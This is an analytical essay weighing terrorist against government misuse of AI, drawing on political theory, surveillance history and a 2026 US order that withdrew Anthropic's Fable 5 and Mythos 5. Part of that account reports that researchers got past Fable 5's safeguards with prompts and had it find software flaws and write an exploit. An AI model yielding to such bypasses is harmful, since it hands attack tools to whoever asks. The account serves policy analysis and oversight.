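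In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a later essay on the forum about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Seth argues that past rulers were cruel largely because they feared rivals or needed other people's labour and land. He thinks a ruler with secure power and an honest, superintelligent adviser would have neither problem and would probably become kinder over time. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, but stresses that he is uncertain. One commenter compared the argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried".

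Seth cannot test his theory on any actual ruler, and he himself puts the chance of disaster at up to one in ten. He applies the theory only to AI that could threaten humanity's existence, not to models that merely help with cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, and he thinks wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer. His argument therefore does not support a government monopoly on current models.

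### If the dangerous step needs visible materials

The first premise is that the weapon is both cheap and very hard to defend against. A weapon that is very hard to defend against can still be expensive because it needs one scarce ingredient.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, cites the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who said that a crude nuclear bomb with a better than even chance of knocking down the World Trade Center would need about a dozen kilos of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. The design was simple enough for another physicist to work it out after reading Taylor's remarks. But nobody knows an easy way to make the powder, and governments control its distribution under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

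When a weapon depends on something rare and easy to track, such as plutonium, inspectors can guard the material without reading anyone's messages. Prevention still has to come before use, but the fourth premise then requires only an authority with power over a few factories and laboratories. Bostrom proposes similar measures for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines, and certain laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers and might not last. If a cheap machine let people make DNA at home, checks on suppliers would no longer be enough.

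The difficulty of the hands-on work also weakens the second premise. Bostrom's claim that someone will use the weapon is very plausible if one person can make it in an afternoon. It is less certain if several people have to work for a year without anyone giving up or telling the police, and the trials with novices suggest that biology is still closer to the second case. Even so, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, so difficulty reduces attempts but does not prevent them all.

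### If defence can catch up

In the LessWrong debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...*, Seth argued that defenders would have to win in every field, because attackers could choose the weakest one. His opponent, cousin_it, answered that the most likely weapons copy themselves, as pathogens and computer worms do, and that the world's "immune systems" against them are improving too. He conceded that someone might invent a weapon that no defence could stop, but considered this far less certain than the danger from all-powerful rulers.

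Seth is right about weapons that could end civilisation in a single attack, since one gap in the defences would be enough. Against less destructive weapons, partial defence still saves lives. A vaccine that arrives after three months is too late for the first victims, but it may prevent most of the deaths. Nielsen notes that whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic also depends on how well people's existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, so a society can make the same pathogen less dangerous without preventing anyone from building it.

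Bostrom himself writes of vulnerabilities that last only until protection becomes affordable. The third premise is then true only for a time. A developer could withhold a model that finds software flaws while defenders use it to fix them, and then release it. That requires a delay and a review date, which is much less than a permanent authority over everyone's computing. The need for restrictions lasts longer in biology, where vaccines and better ventilation take years to reach everyone.

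### If the central authority is a likely attacker

A monopoly reduces the number of people who can use a weapon, but it also makes those people more dangerous and gives others a reason to seize control from them. Bostrom notes that during the 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

He also describes a kind of vulnerability in which powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for example because whoever strikes first survives. Domestic surveillance does not solve that problem, and he thinks it might make it worse. The deadliest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

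The fourth premise depends on how the risk from the authority compares with the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 would-be attackers together pose a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe. A monopoly that prevents nine-tenths of these attacks, but has a 3% yearly chance of causing an equal catastrophe by abusing the same capability, reduces the total risk to about 4%. If there are only ten such attackers, the same monopoly raises the risk from 0.1% to about 3%.

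An authority can also abuse the monopoly without using the weapon. To enforce the ban, it needs to know what people are building, and a ministry can use that knowledge against a trade union. Controls that give the state little information about citizens, such as training a commercial model to refuse requests for pathogen designs, avoid much of this danger.

### Whether people can correct a bad state

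Vermeule (2011) cited a finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 per person, in 1995 dollars, had become authoritarian. The United States was far above that level. The finding is good evidence that rich democracies have been stable, but it comes from a period when every government needed human soldiers and officials.

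Newer cases make it less reassuring. *The Specter of Dictatorship* (Driesen, 2021) examines how chief executives contributed to democratic decline in Hungary, Poland and Turkey, all of which were richer than the threshold when the decline began. Polish voters removed their governing party in 2023, so decline can be reversible. *Trump's Constitutional Dictatorship* (Danner, August 2026) argues that Donald Trump has imposed a "constitutional dictatorship" on the United States, as Lincoln and Roosevelt did, but without a true emergency. This critic's judgement, which many of Trump's supporters would reject, directly contradicts Posner and Vermeule's view that Americans need not worry about dictatorship.

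If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, mutiny and disobedience become less likely to end a dictatorship. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a tentative critique of Bostrom, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because it could make totalitarian lock-in more likely, meaning that people could no longer reverse totalitarian rule from within. Bostrom similarly worries that a world government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system.

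The fifth premise relies on a contrast between a final attack and a temporary tyranny. The contrast holds if the attack kills everyone, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity. Deaths on that scale would be unprecedented, though almost 7 billion people would survive and could rebuild. If a state used the threat of such an attack to make itself impossible to remove, its subjects might have no comparable chance to recover.

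## The argument for putting government misuse first

Four arguments support treating government misuse as the greater risk. A state can do more harm than terrorists and keep doing it for longer. Its victims have nobody stronger to turn to. Killing and repression are worse when they come from the institution that demands people's obedience. Finally, measures against terrorism often make most people safer at the expense of a few. The arguments are independent of one another, and they do not all lead to the same rules about AI.

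### Magnitude and permanence

Terrorists work in secret with little money, and most have to stop once the police find them. A government can raise taxes, recruit openly and carry on for decades, which is how a few twentieth-century regimes killed tens of millions of people. AI might also make such a regime permanent by replacing the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse orders.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the risk of permanent dictatorship well before today's AI existed, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, and admitted that this involved guesswork. In the chapter, he also lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries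 does not decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left.

Caplan therefore mostly fears world government. He warned that people who want one to prevent global catastrophes could be making a greater threat more likely. Bostrom, who later argued for worldwide preventive policing, co-edited the book.

A permanent harm can outweigh a much larger temporary one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic kills a billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 40 billion years of life. Suppose also that a world dictatorship rules 8 billion people and reduces the value of each year of their lives by a tenth. After 50 years the dictatorship has done as much harm as the pandemic, and after 1,000 years 20 times as much. A dictatorship lasting 1,000 years would therefore be the larger risk unless it was less than a twentieth as likely as the pandemic. This reasoning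 applies only to attacks that humanity could survive, since extinction would also be permanent.

An obvious objection is that lock-in is speculative. Caplan himself wrote on Econlib (2005) that the major totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived, which he found consoling. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. The ruler's death mattered a great deal in both countries because the successors did not want to continue as before.

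AI could remove this weakness. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of a ruler's goals and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. This would require AI that reliably does what its owner intends, which engineers cannot yet build. It would also require that no rival state interfere.

An engineered pandemic started by terrorists and a dictatorship that could never end are both speculative. Neither has happened, so anyone who dismisses one for lack of precedent should apply the same standard to the other. Government misuse that falls short of permanent dictatorship has a long record. One family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, mostly without AI.

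Amodei also ranks the two risks, without relying on a thousand-year forecast. In his January 2026 essay, after describing the danger from terrorists, he wrote that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about people using AI to wield or seize power. He thinks the two dangers come from different actors. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the most dangerous. Causing destruction requires only a weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against, so the danger comes from the most numerous actors, who are mostly small.

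Amodei's ranking supports only part of the case against governments, because his category also includes the conquest of other countries and abuses by AI companies. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then companies like his own. He gives no probabilities for comparing these dangers with terrorism.

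He still wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, and Anthropic supplies it to American defence and intelligence agencies. But he would forbid particular uses, above all mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He sees a gap in American law, for example, because the constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. That mattered little when nobody could have listened to all the recordings. Since AI could transcribe them and work out each speaker's loyalties, he would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

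### Nobody above the state

After terrorists bomb a market, the police look for them and try to prevent the next attack, but if the secret police torture a prisoner, the prisoner's family would have to complain to the government that employs the torturers.

John Locke made this point against absolute monarchy in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Defenders of monarchy said that people had accepted a ruler to be safe from one another. Locke replied in section 93 that nobody would make such a bargain if it left the ruler free to do as he liked. People would be taking care to avoid "pole-cats, or foxes" but thinking it safe "to be devoured by lions".

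Locke also wrote, in section 137, that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone exposed to 100,000 separate men. The commander's intentions may be no better than theirs, and his force is 100,000 times greater. In Locke's account, a subject might defend himself against a single robber or take him to court, but nobody on earth can hear his appeal against an absolute ruler.

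This comparison assumes that each of the 100,000 men has only one man's strength. If any of them could start a pandemic, facing them separately might be worse than facing their commander. Locke's argument is therefore weaker for the weapons that worry Bostrom, which favour attack over defence, than for ordinary ones.

Another reply is that elections and courts can correct a government, while nothing can undo a pandemic. Locke would have agreed about elections and courts, because the rulers he compared to lions were above the law. He feared assemblies less when their members later returned to ordinary life under the laws they had made. He also held that the people keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust.

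In Britain, a court ruling led Parliament to correct a counterterrorism policy. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial for as long as they could not be deported. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this violated human rights, partly because it applied only to foreigners although some British citizens posed a similar threat. Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and could apply to citizens too. By then, some of the men had spent three years in prison.

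The contrast between government misuse and a pandemic is less sharp than it sounds, because elections and vaccines can prevent further deaths but cannot bring back people who have already died. It therefore matters which harm is easier to stop once it has begun. In a country with independent courts and contested elections, that is probably government misuse, but in a dictatorship the pandemic may well end first.

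The lack of a remedy is thus a strong reason to fear autocracies and a weaker one to fear working democracies. In a democracy, it is mainly a reason to protect the courts, elections and legislatures that provide the remedy. Locke thought people could resist unlawful force with force when all else failed. AI makes protecting these institutions more important because people would have much less chance against an army that did not need human soldiers.

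### Whether harm by the state is a worse wrong

The political theorist Judith Shklar, who fled Latvia as a Jewish refugee during the Second World War, gave one of the best-known arguments for fearing the state above all. In her 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear", she wanted liberals to begin with the cruelty people most need to escape, and only then consider the good they might achieve. As Gambino (2018) explains, she thought older liberals such as Locke had too little sense of history, and she relied on the memory of the world since 1914.

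Her earlier book *Ordinary Vices* explains why this leads to suspicion of governments. She wrote that the power to govern is also the power to inflict fear and cruelty, and that no amount of benevolence can protect an unarmed population from it. The people who most need restraint are those with "most of the instruments of intimidation closest at hand". She therefore wanted limited, predictable government and rights that citizens could enforce, because such rights spread power among many people.

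Shklar also rejected the hope of living comfortably under a kind ruler without any political responsibility. Some of the LessWrong writers who defend concentrated power have a similar hope, since they expect rich and secure rulers to treat everyone else well. Shklar's objection applies even if no one can show that a particular ruler is cruel, because she thought people should not have to rely on a ruler's kindness.

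This is mainly an argument about power. It does not show that ten murders by the police are worse than ten by terrorists. One possible reason to think they are is that a government claims a right to obedience and punishes people who resist, so its victims are not even allowed to defend themselves. Another is that it acts in its citizens' name and with their taxes. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a similar point about the brutal interrogations that American officials carried out after 2001. Even if the interrogations made Americans safer, he writes, it is shameful for them to know that their safety came from mistreating prisoners.

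But a state also wrongs its citizens when it fails to protect them. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* explains that Shklar wanted to eliminate cruelty between people as well as cruelty by the state. Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, describes the state in this kind of politics as a shield that protects individuals even from its own agents, but protection from those agents alone would do little for the victims of a bombing.

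In September 2004, terrorists took more than a thousand hostages at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and over 330 people died. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Russian authorities had received fairly specific warnings of an attack and done too little to prevent it. The court also faulted security forces for using tank guns, grenade launchers and flamethrowers while hostages were still inside.

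Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to prevent a killing, and they may be right. This affects the ranking only when the two risks are close in size. Suppose a murder by the state counts as twice as bad as a murder by terrorists. Government misuse then ranks first if its expected deaths are more than half those from terrorism, but terrorism still ranks first if they are a tenth. This weighting therefore cannot settle a disagreement about whether AI will help someone kill a million people.

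### Whose liberty pays for whose safety

Politicians often describe counter-terrorism policy as a balance between liberty and security, as if everyone gave up a little of one to get more of the other. Waldron calls this view treacherous because easy cases make it persuasive. Passengers who take off their shoes at an airport all bear the same small inconvenience and all get a safer flight. Governments then use the same reasoning to justify spying without warrants, mass detention and abusive interrogation.

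Those measures burden some people much more than others. In one of Waldron's examples, a passenger sees Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them. The other passengers may feel safer, but the men lose their liberty. He also discusses the thousands of young men of Arab and Muslim descent whom the US Justice Department detained in 2001 and 2002. He argues that rights should limit what a majority can demand of a minority, so a majority should not be able to trade those rights away whenever it feels afraid.

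Security policies can take away some people's safety as well as their liberty. In July 2005, London police looking for bombers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, at an Underground station. An estimate of the security a policy provides should subtract the danger it creates for people like him. The choice that politicians present as one between liberty and security is therefore partly a choice about whom to keep safe.

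For AI, this means looking at whom each control burdens. A model that refuses everyone who asks how to make a pathogen more deadly is applying a rule much like the airport check. The rule burdens biologists more than other people, but most users would not miss the information. The 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models was more like removing the men from the flight, since it restricted only one group, based on nationality. A system that scanned messages only in a minority's language would be worse still, because the minority would lose their privacy to make other people safer.

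Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes two versions of the balance metaphor, a trade-off and a set of scales, and finds both flawed. Defenders of the metaphor can reply that a government that rejects it still has to decide how much surveillance to allow. Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, observes that even people who try to reject the metaphor end up using it. Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, but not those that the law treats as absolute, such as the right not to be tortured.

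A further reply, close to Hobbes's view, is that security must come first because nobody can enjoy rights without being alive and reasonably safe. Waldron answers in *Safety and security* that being necessary for rights does not give security absolute priority. If people value security because it lets them enjoy their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. He adds that people also value survival for its own sake, so the argument does not make safety unimportant.

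In a review for The New York Review of Books, Waldron also rejects comparisons that treat terrorism as a minor problem because it kills few people. *Civil Liberties in an Era of Mass Terrorism* compares terrorism with sport utility vehicles, which reputedly do more harm in the United States each year than all terrorist acts together, and argues for a response in proportion to the danger. Waldron argues that three attacks as large as those of September 2001 would still have left about 99.997% of Americans alive, but the country would not have been secure in any ordinary sense. He regards security as partly a collective good, because people depend on one another to keep schools, shops and public transport running.

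His objection gives a reason to reject some controls even when they would reduce total harm, because they place too much of the burden on too few people. It therefore does not establish that government misuse is the larger risk. Someone who thinks terrorism is the greater danger can accept the objection and still support controls whose burden everyone shares.

### How attacks lead to repression

Terrorist attacks can cause government repression, although all four arguments treat terrorism and government misuse as separate dangers. In *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (2009), Piazza and Walsh studied many countries and found that governments carried out more extrajudicial killings and disappearances after transnational terrorist attacks. They found no clear effect on torture, political imprisonment or freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion.

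Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers reached a partly different result in *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010), which covered 111 countries from 1973 to 2002. They found that terrorism reduced respect for basic rights "significantly, but not dramatically", increasing torture and political imprisonment as well as killings by the state. Like Piazza and Walsh, they found no effect on political freedoms. The evidence that attacks lead to state killings is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they lead to torture or imprisonment.

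Cause and effect are hard to separate because repression may also provoke terrorism. In *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism* (2010), Walsh and Piazza found that states that violated these rights suffered more attacks. A country with both problems may be in a cycle that began long before the data begin. Such studies also rate each country's treatment of people on coarse scales and may miss secret surveillance altogether.

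Surveillance grew a great deal after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Forty-five days after the attacks, President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers to search and monitor. The National Security Agency later used section 215 of the act to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, with the numbers and times but not what people said. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, leaked a court order for the records. By 2012, Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries that had passed counter-terrorism laws since the attacks.

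In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed the telephone programme and could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. This is another example of a democracy correcting itself, but the correction came almost fourteen years after the collection began and depended on a leak.

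Officials also used the new powers on people who had nothing to do with terrorism. According to a 2022 US surveillance court opinion, the FBI improperly searched messages that the government had collected while monitoring foreigners abroad. The FBI had looked for people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. By May 2017, according to Amnesty International, the authorities had issued 639 orders under emergency powers to keep specific people away from demonstrations, and 574 of these concerned protests against a labour law.

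Fear may explain some of these decisions. *The Weakness of the Strong* reviews terrorism against liberal democracies since the mid-nineteenth century and concludes that these governments have often exaggerated the threat. Leaders justify emergency measures by claiming that the nation's life is at risk, although terrorists are far less dangerous than an invading army. Or a government may already want the powers and use an attack as an excuse. The protesters affected are harmed equally in either case.

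It is hard to test whether repression prevents attacks. In his New York Review article, Waldron discusses a book by the legal scholars David Cole and Jules Lobel, who argued that detention and abusive interrogation had made Americans less safe by alienating Muslim communities, making allies less willing to help and giving terrorists material for recruitment. Waldron found much of this persuasive but noted that the United States had suffered no further successful attack on the scale of 2001, although Cole and Lobel's reasoning implied that one was becoming more likely. The Bush administration could claim that its methods had worked, but it had little proof that it had stopped any serious plot.

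### Why a strict ranking does not work

Under a strict ranking, a developer or legislator would always reduce the more important risk first, and would consider the other only when two options are equal on the first. This rule is unreliable because terrorist attacks can lead to government repression. Suppose a developer who ranks government misuse first gives everyone full access to a model, including its help with pathogens, because any restriction might strengthen the state. If a terrorist then uses the model to kill thousands of people, the government may well demand control of every powerful model and far more surveillance of their users, which would make government misuse more likely.

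The opposite ranking has a similar problem. A legislator who puts terrorism first might give the police unlimited access to people's conversations with AI systems. If the police used that access against a minority, they could drive people to join the groups they were trying to stop.

People who fear governments more than terrorists therefore have their own reason to prevent attacks. Governments that respond with repression are still responsible for it, because they choose how to use the opportunity an attack gives them. Legislators are more likely to accept warrants, expiry dates and independent review in a calm year than in the weeks after an attack, so a country that wants such limits on the state's use of AI should adopt them in advance.

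Preventing attacks helps with both risks only if the prevention does not itself repress people. A model's refusal to design pathogens largely meets this condition, but a searchable register of AI users does not. The register might prevent an attack that would have led to more surveillance, but it would introduce some of that surveillance immediately, even if no one was planning an attack.

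## What controls on private users do to the power of the state

Officials learn nothing about a user when a model refuses a request, but most other controls aimed at private attackers affect the state's power more. Some let officials find out who uses AI and for what, and others give them a say over who gets the strongest models and when.

| Control | Effect on a terrorist | What the state can gain | Variant that gives the state less |
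|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Excludes known suspects but misses people with clean records | A list of users and a way to exclude whole groups | Proof of eligibility without a name |
| Retained logs | Can reveal a plot spread over many harmless-looking requests | A searchable record of what people ask | Short retention and a warrant for each search |
| Trusted access | Keeps the strongest tools from most attackers | Influence over who gets them | Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal |
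| Early access for government | Lets testers find dangerous abilities before release | First use of those abilities | Access for testers only, with a deadline |
| Power to block a release | Can keep a dangerous model from the public | Leverage over developers | A veto limited to named risks, with court review |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Can deny an attacker the material for a weapon | Records of a few specialised purchases | Suppliers keep the records and report only suspicious orders |

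### Identity checks

An identity check can exclude people on a watch list, and it helps the police trace an attacker afterwards. It does little against someone who has no record, uses stolen papers or expects to die in the attack.

The same check can give the state a great deal of power. Once a developer has its users' passport details, a government can order it to cut off members of an opposition party or citizens of a particular country.

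A developer can often establish that someone is eligible without learning who they are. A university's safety office, for example, could inspect a biologist's papers once and issue a digitally signed credential, which the biologist keeps on a phone. The phone can then prove cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. If the credential always produces the same pseudonym for the same developer, the developer can still ban someone who abuses the model.

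Anonymous credentials protect users only if the state does not control who issues them, since a ministry could otherwise deny them to its critics. They also make an attacker harder to find. Designers could let a court and the issuer together reveal a single user's name, but a later government might use that mechanism for its own purposes.

### Logs

Besides exposing plots split over many innocent-looking requests, logs help a developer catch users who have bypassed a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason for the company's 30-day storage rule, and acknowledges that the rule harms its relations with customers.

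A developer that stores conversations for only thirty days may miss a slow project. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had eight weeks and mostly failed, so a real attacker might need months. The developer could delete most conversations on schedule and extend storage only for the few that its filters flag.

Keeping every user's records for years is much more dangerous to citizens than keeping them for weeks, because a government can demand any record that still exists. Suppose a new government wants the names of everyone who has asked a chatbot how to organise a strike. A 30-day log would reveal only the past month's questions, but a five-year log would also reveal what people asked under the previous government, when they had no reason to be careful. Requiring a warrant for each named person would prevent officials from searching everyone's records this way.

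A duty to report users can bypass a warrant requirement, because the developer then sends information without waiting for a warrant. In June 2026, Anthropic agreed to inform the US government of any malicious activity, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. A bomb plot is clearly malicious, but a hostile official might also apply the word to an activist who tests a police app for security flaws, so it matters who defines it and whether the definition is public.

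### Trusted access and early access

Trusted access keeps a model's most dangerous abilities away from nearly all potential attackers, though it can still admit an insider with good credentials. If the government chooses who gets access, it also decides which organisations can defend themselves best. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that in June the government cleared more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Claude Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly objected to an earlier partner, a South Korean telecommunications provider, because they thought it was too close to China.

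Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable priority, but it leaves out many people who may need protection from the state. A newspaper that wants to protect its sources' phones from police hackers would not obviously qualify. Published criteria and an appeal to a body outside the government would at least let it apply and contest a refusal.

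Early access gives a government a model before the public gets it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which American developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Government specialists can then test for dangers that a company may lack the knowledge to recognise, especially those involving weapons whose details are secret.

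The testers also learn how to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises designated government partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. If a model can find unknown flaws in phones, an intelligence agency would most want it before phone makers fix them. A safer arrangement would keep the testers separate from the police and intelligence agencies, let them use the model only for testing, and give phone makers access at the same time, though a government might not obey these limits.

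Each of these stages also delays the public's access. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland has pointed out that delaying public release while a company uses a model internally widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Suppose, as an illustration, that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Someone who gets each model *d* months early can then complete tasks longer by a factor of:

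*2^(d/4)*

A one-month lead gives a factor of about 1.2, and a six-month lead about 2.8. The lead could grow if the company uses the unreleased model to build its successor. Journalists, legislators and outside researchers can judge only from the weaker public models, so they get less warning of what is coming. The developer of a model that is too dangerous to release should therefore also ask whether its own staff can safely use the model without outside supervision.

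### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest example of a government blocking a model began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

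Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Its central demand, quoted in NewsTimes (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The term covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed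 available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a bypass that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

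Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

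Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools. According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

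Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. That is a good reason for the government to take reports of a bypass seriously, but it does not show that this bypass was dangerous.

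### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations also let it tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence because a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

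The regulations cited in the letter concern particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The stated grounds did not include terrorism, and the order would have let an American extremist keep using Fable 5.

It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to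 remote access, which suggests its members thought the department did not yet have that power.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to recovering a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is difficult but possible. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export, so the possibility of copying a model may not be enough to make giving a foreigner access to it an export either.

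Rozenshtein nevertheless found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if people need them to build or use cyber weapons. This theory is a much stronger basis for blocking those answers than for barring all foreigners from the model.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains. The government could therefore rely on the same interpretation again.

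### How access returned

On 26 June the department allowed the approved American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further explanation. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

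By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interfered more often with harmless programming. So even if the government was right about the danger, there was a much narrower remedy than withdrawing two models from everyone, although Anthropic took up to two and a half weeks to produce it.

Besides a better filter, the government gained Anthropic's agreement to work on protocols for future models as well as these two, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. An engineer can test whether a filter stops a particular technique, but the officials in charge can define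 "US interests" however they want.

Anthropic negotiated while its best products were offline, a few weeks after filing confidentially to go public. It might have made some of these promises anyway, since it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, but a company under such pressure may agree to things that no legislature has required. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request, announced on the same day as the partial return of Mythos, suggests that officials may not need to issue an order once companies have seen them use one.

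Many critics suspected the order was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that the administration had again singled out one company for reasons other than national security. Christakis wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, or might simply be a disproportionate response.

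The public evidence does not show whether the department sent the letter in good faith or to punish Anthropic. It could have sent the same letter for either reason, because it did not have to publish its evidence, apply the same test to other companies' models or give Anthropic time to fix the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to resolve it.

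Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress challenged the controls on 18 June, sending Lutnick 12 questions in a letter that the Office of Representative Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and who would decide when access could return. This pressure may have helped to end the controls quickly. A developer in the same position would have had far less help in a country without an independent press, legislature or courts.

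### What a nationality check would have changed

Anthropic's inability to check nationality made the order more harmful in the short term but also harder to sustain. With such a check, most of its American customers, including hospitals and software firms, would have kept Fable 5 without interruption. But the order would then have fallen almost entirely on foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and the government would have faced less pressure to lift it.

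Enforcing such a rule would take much more than a passport check at login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies also build models into internal tools, customer services and software agents. A bank whose programming tool sends requests to Fable 5 would need to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who uses it. Thousands of employers would have to sort their staff by nationality, and the government could later use the resulting records to exclude people from other services.

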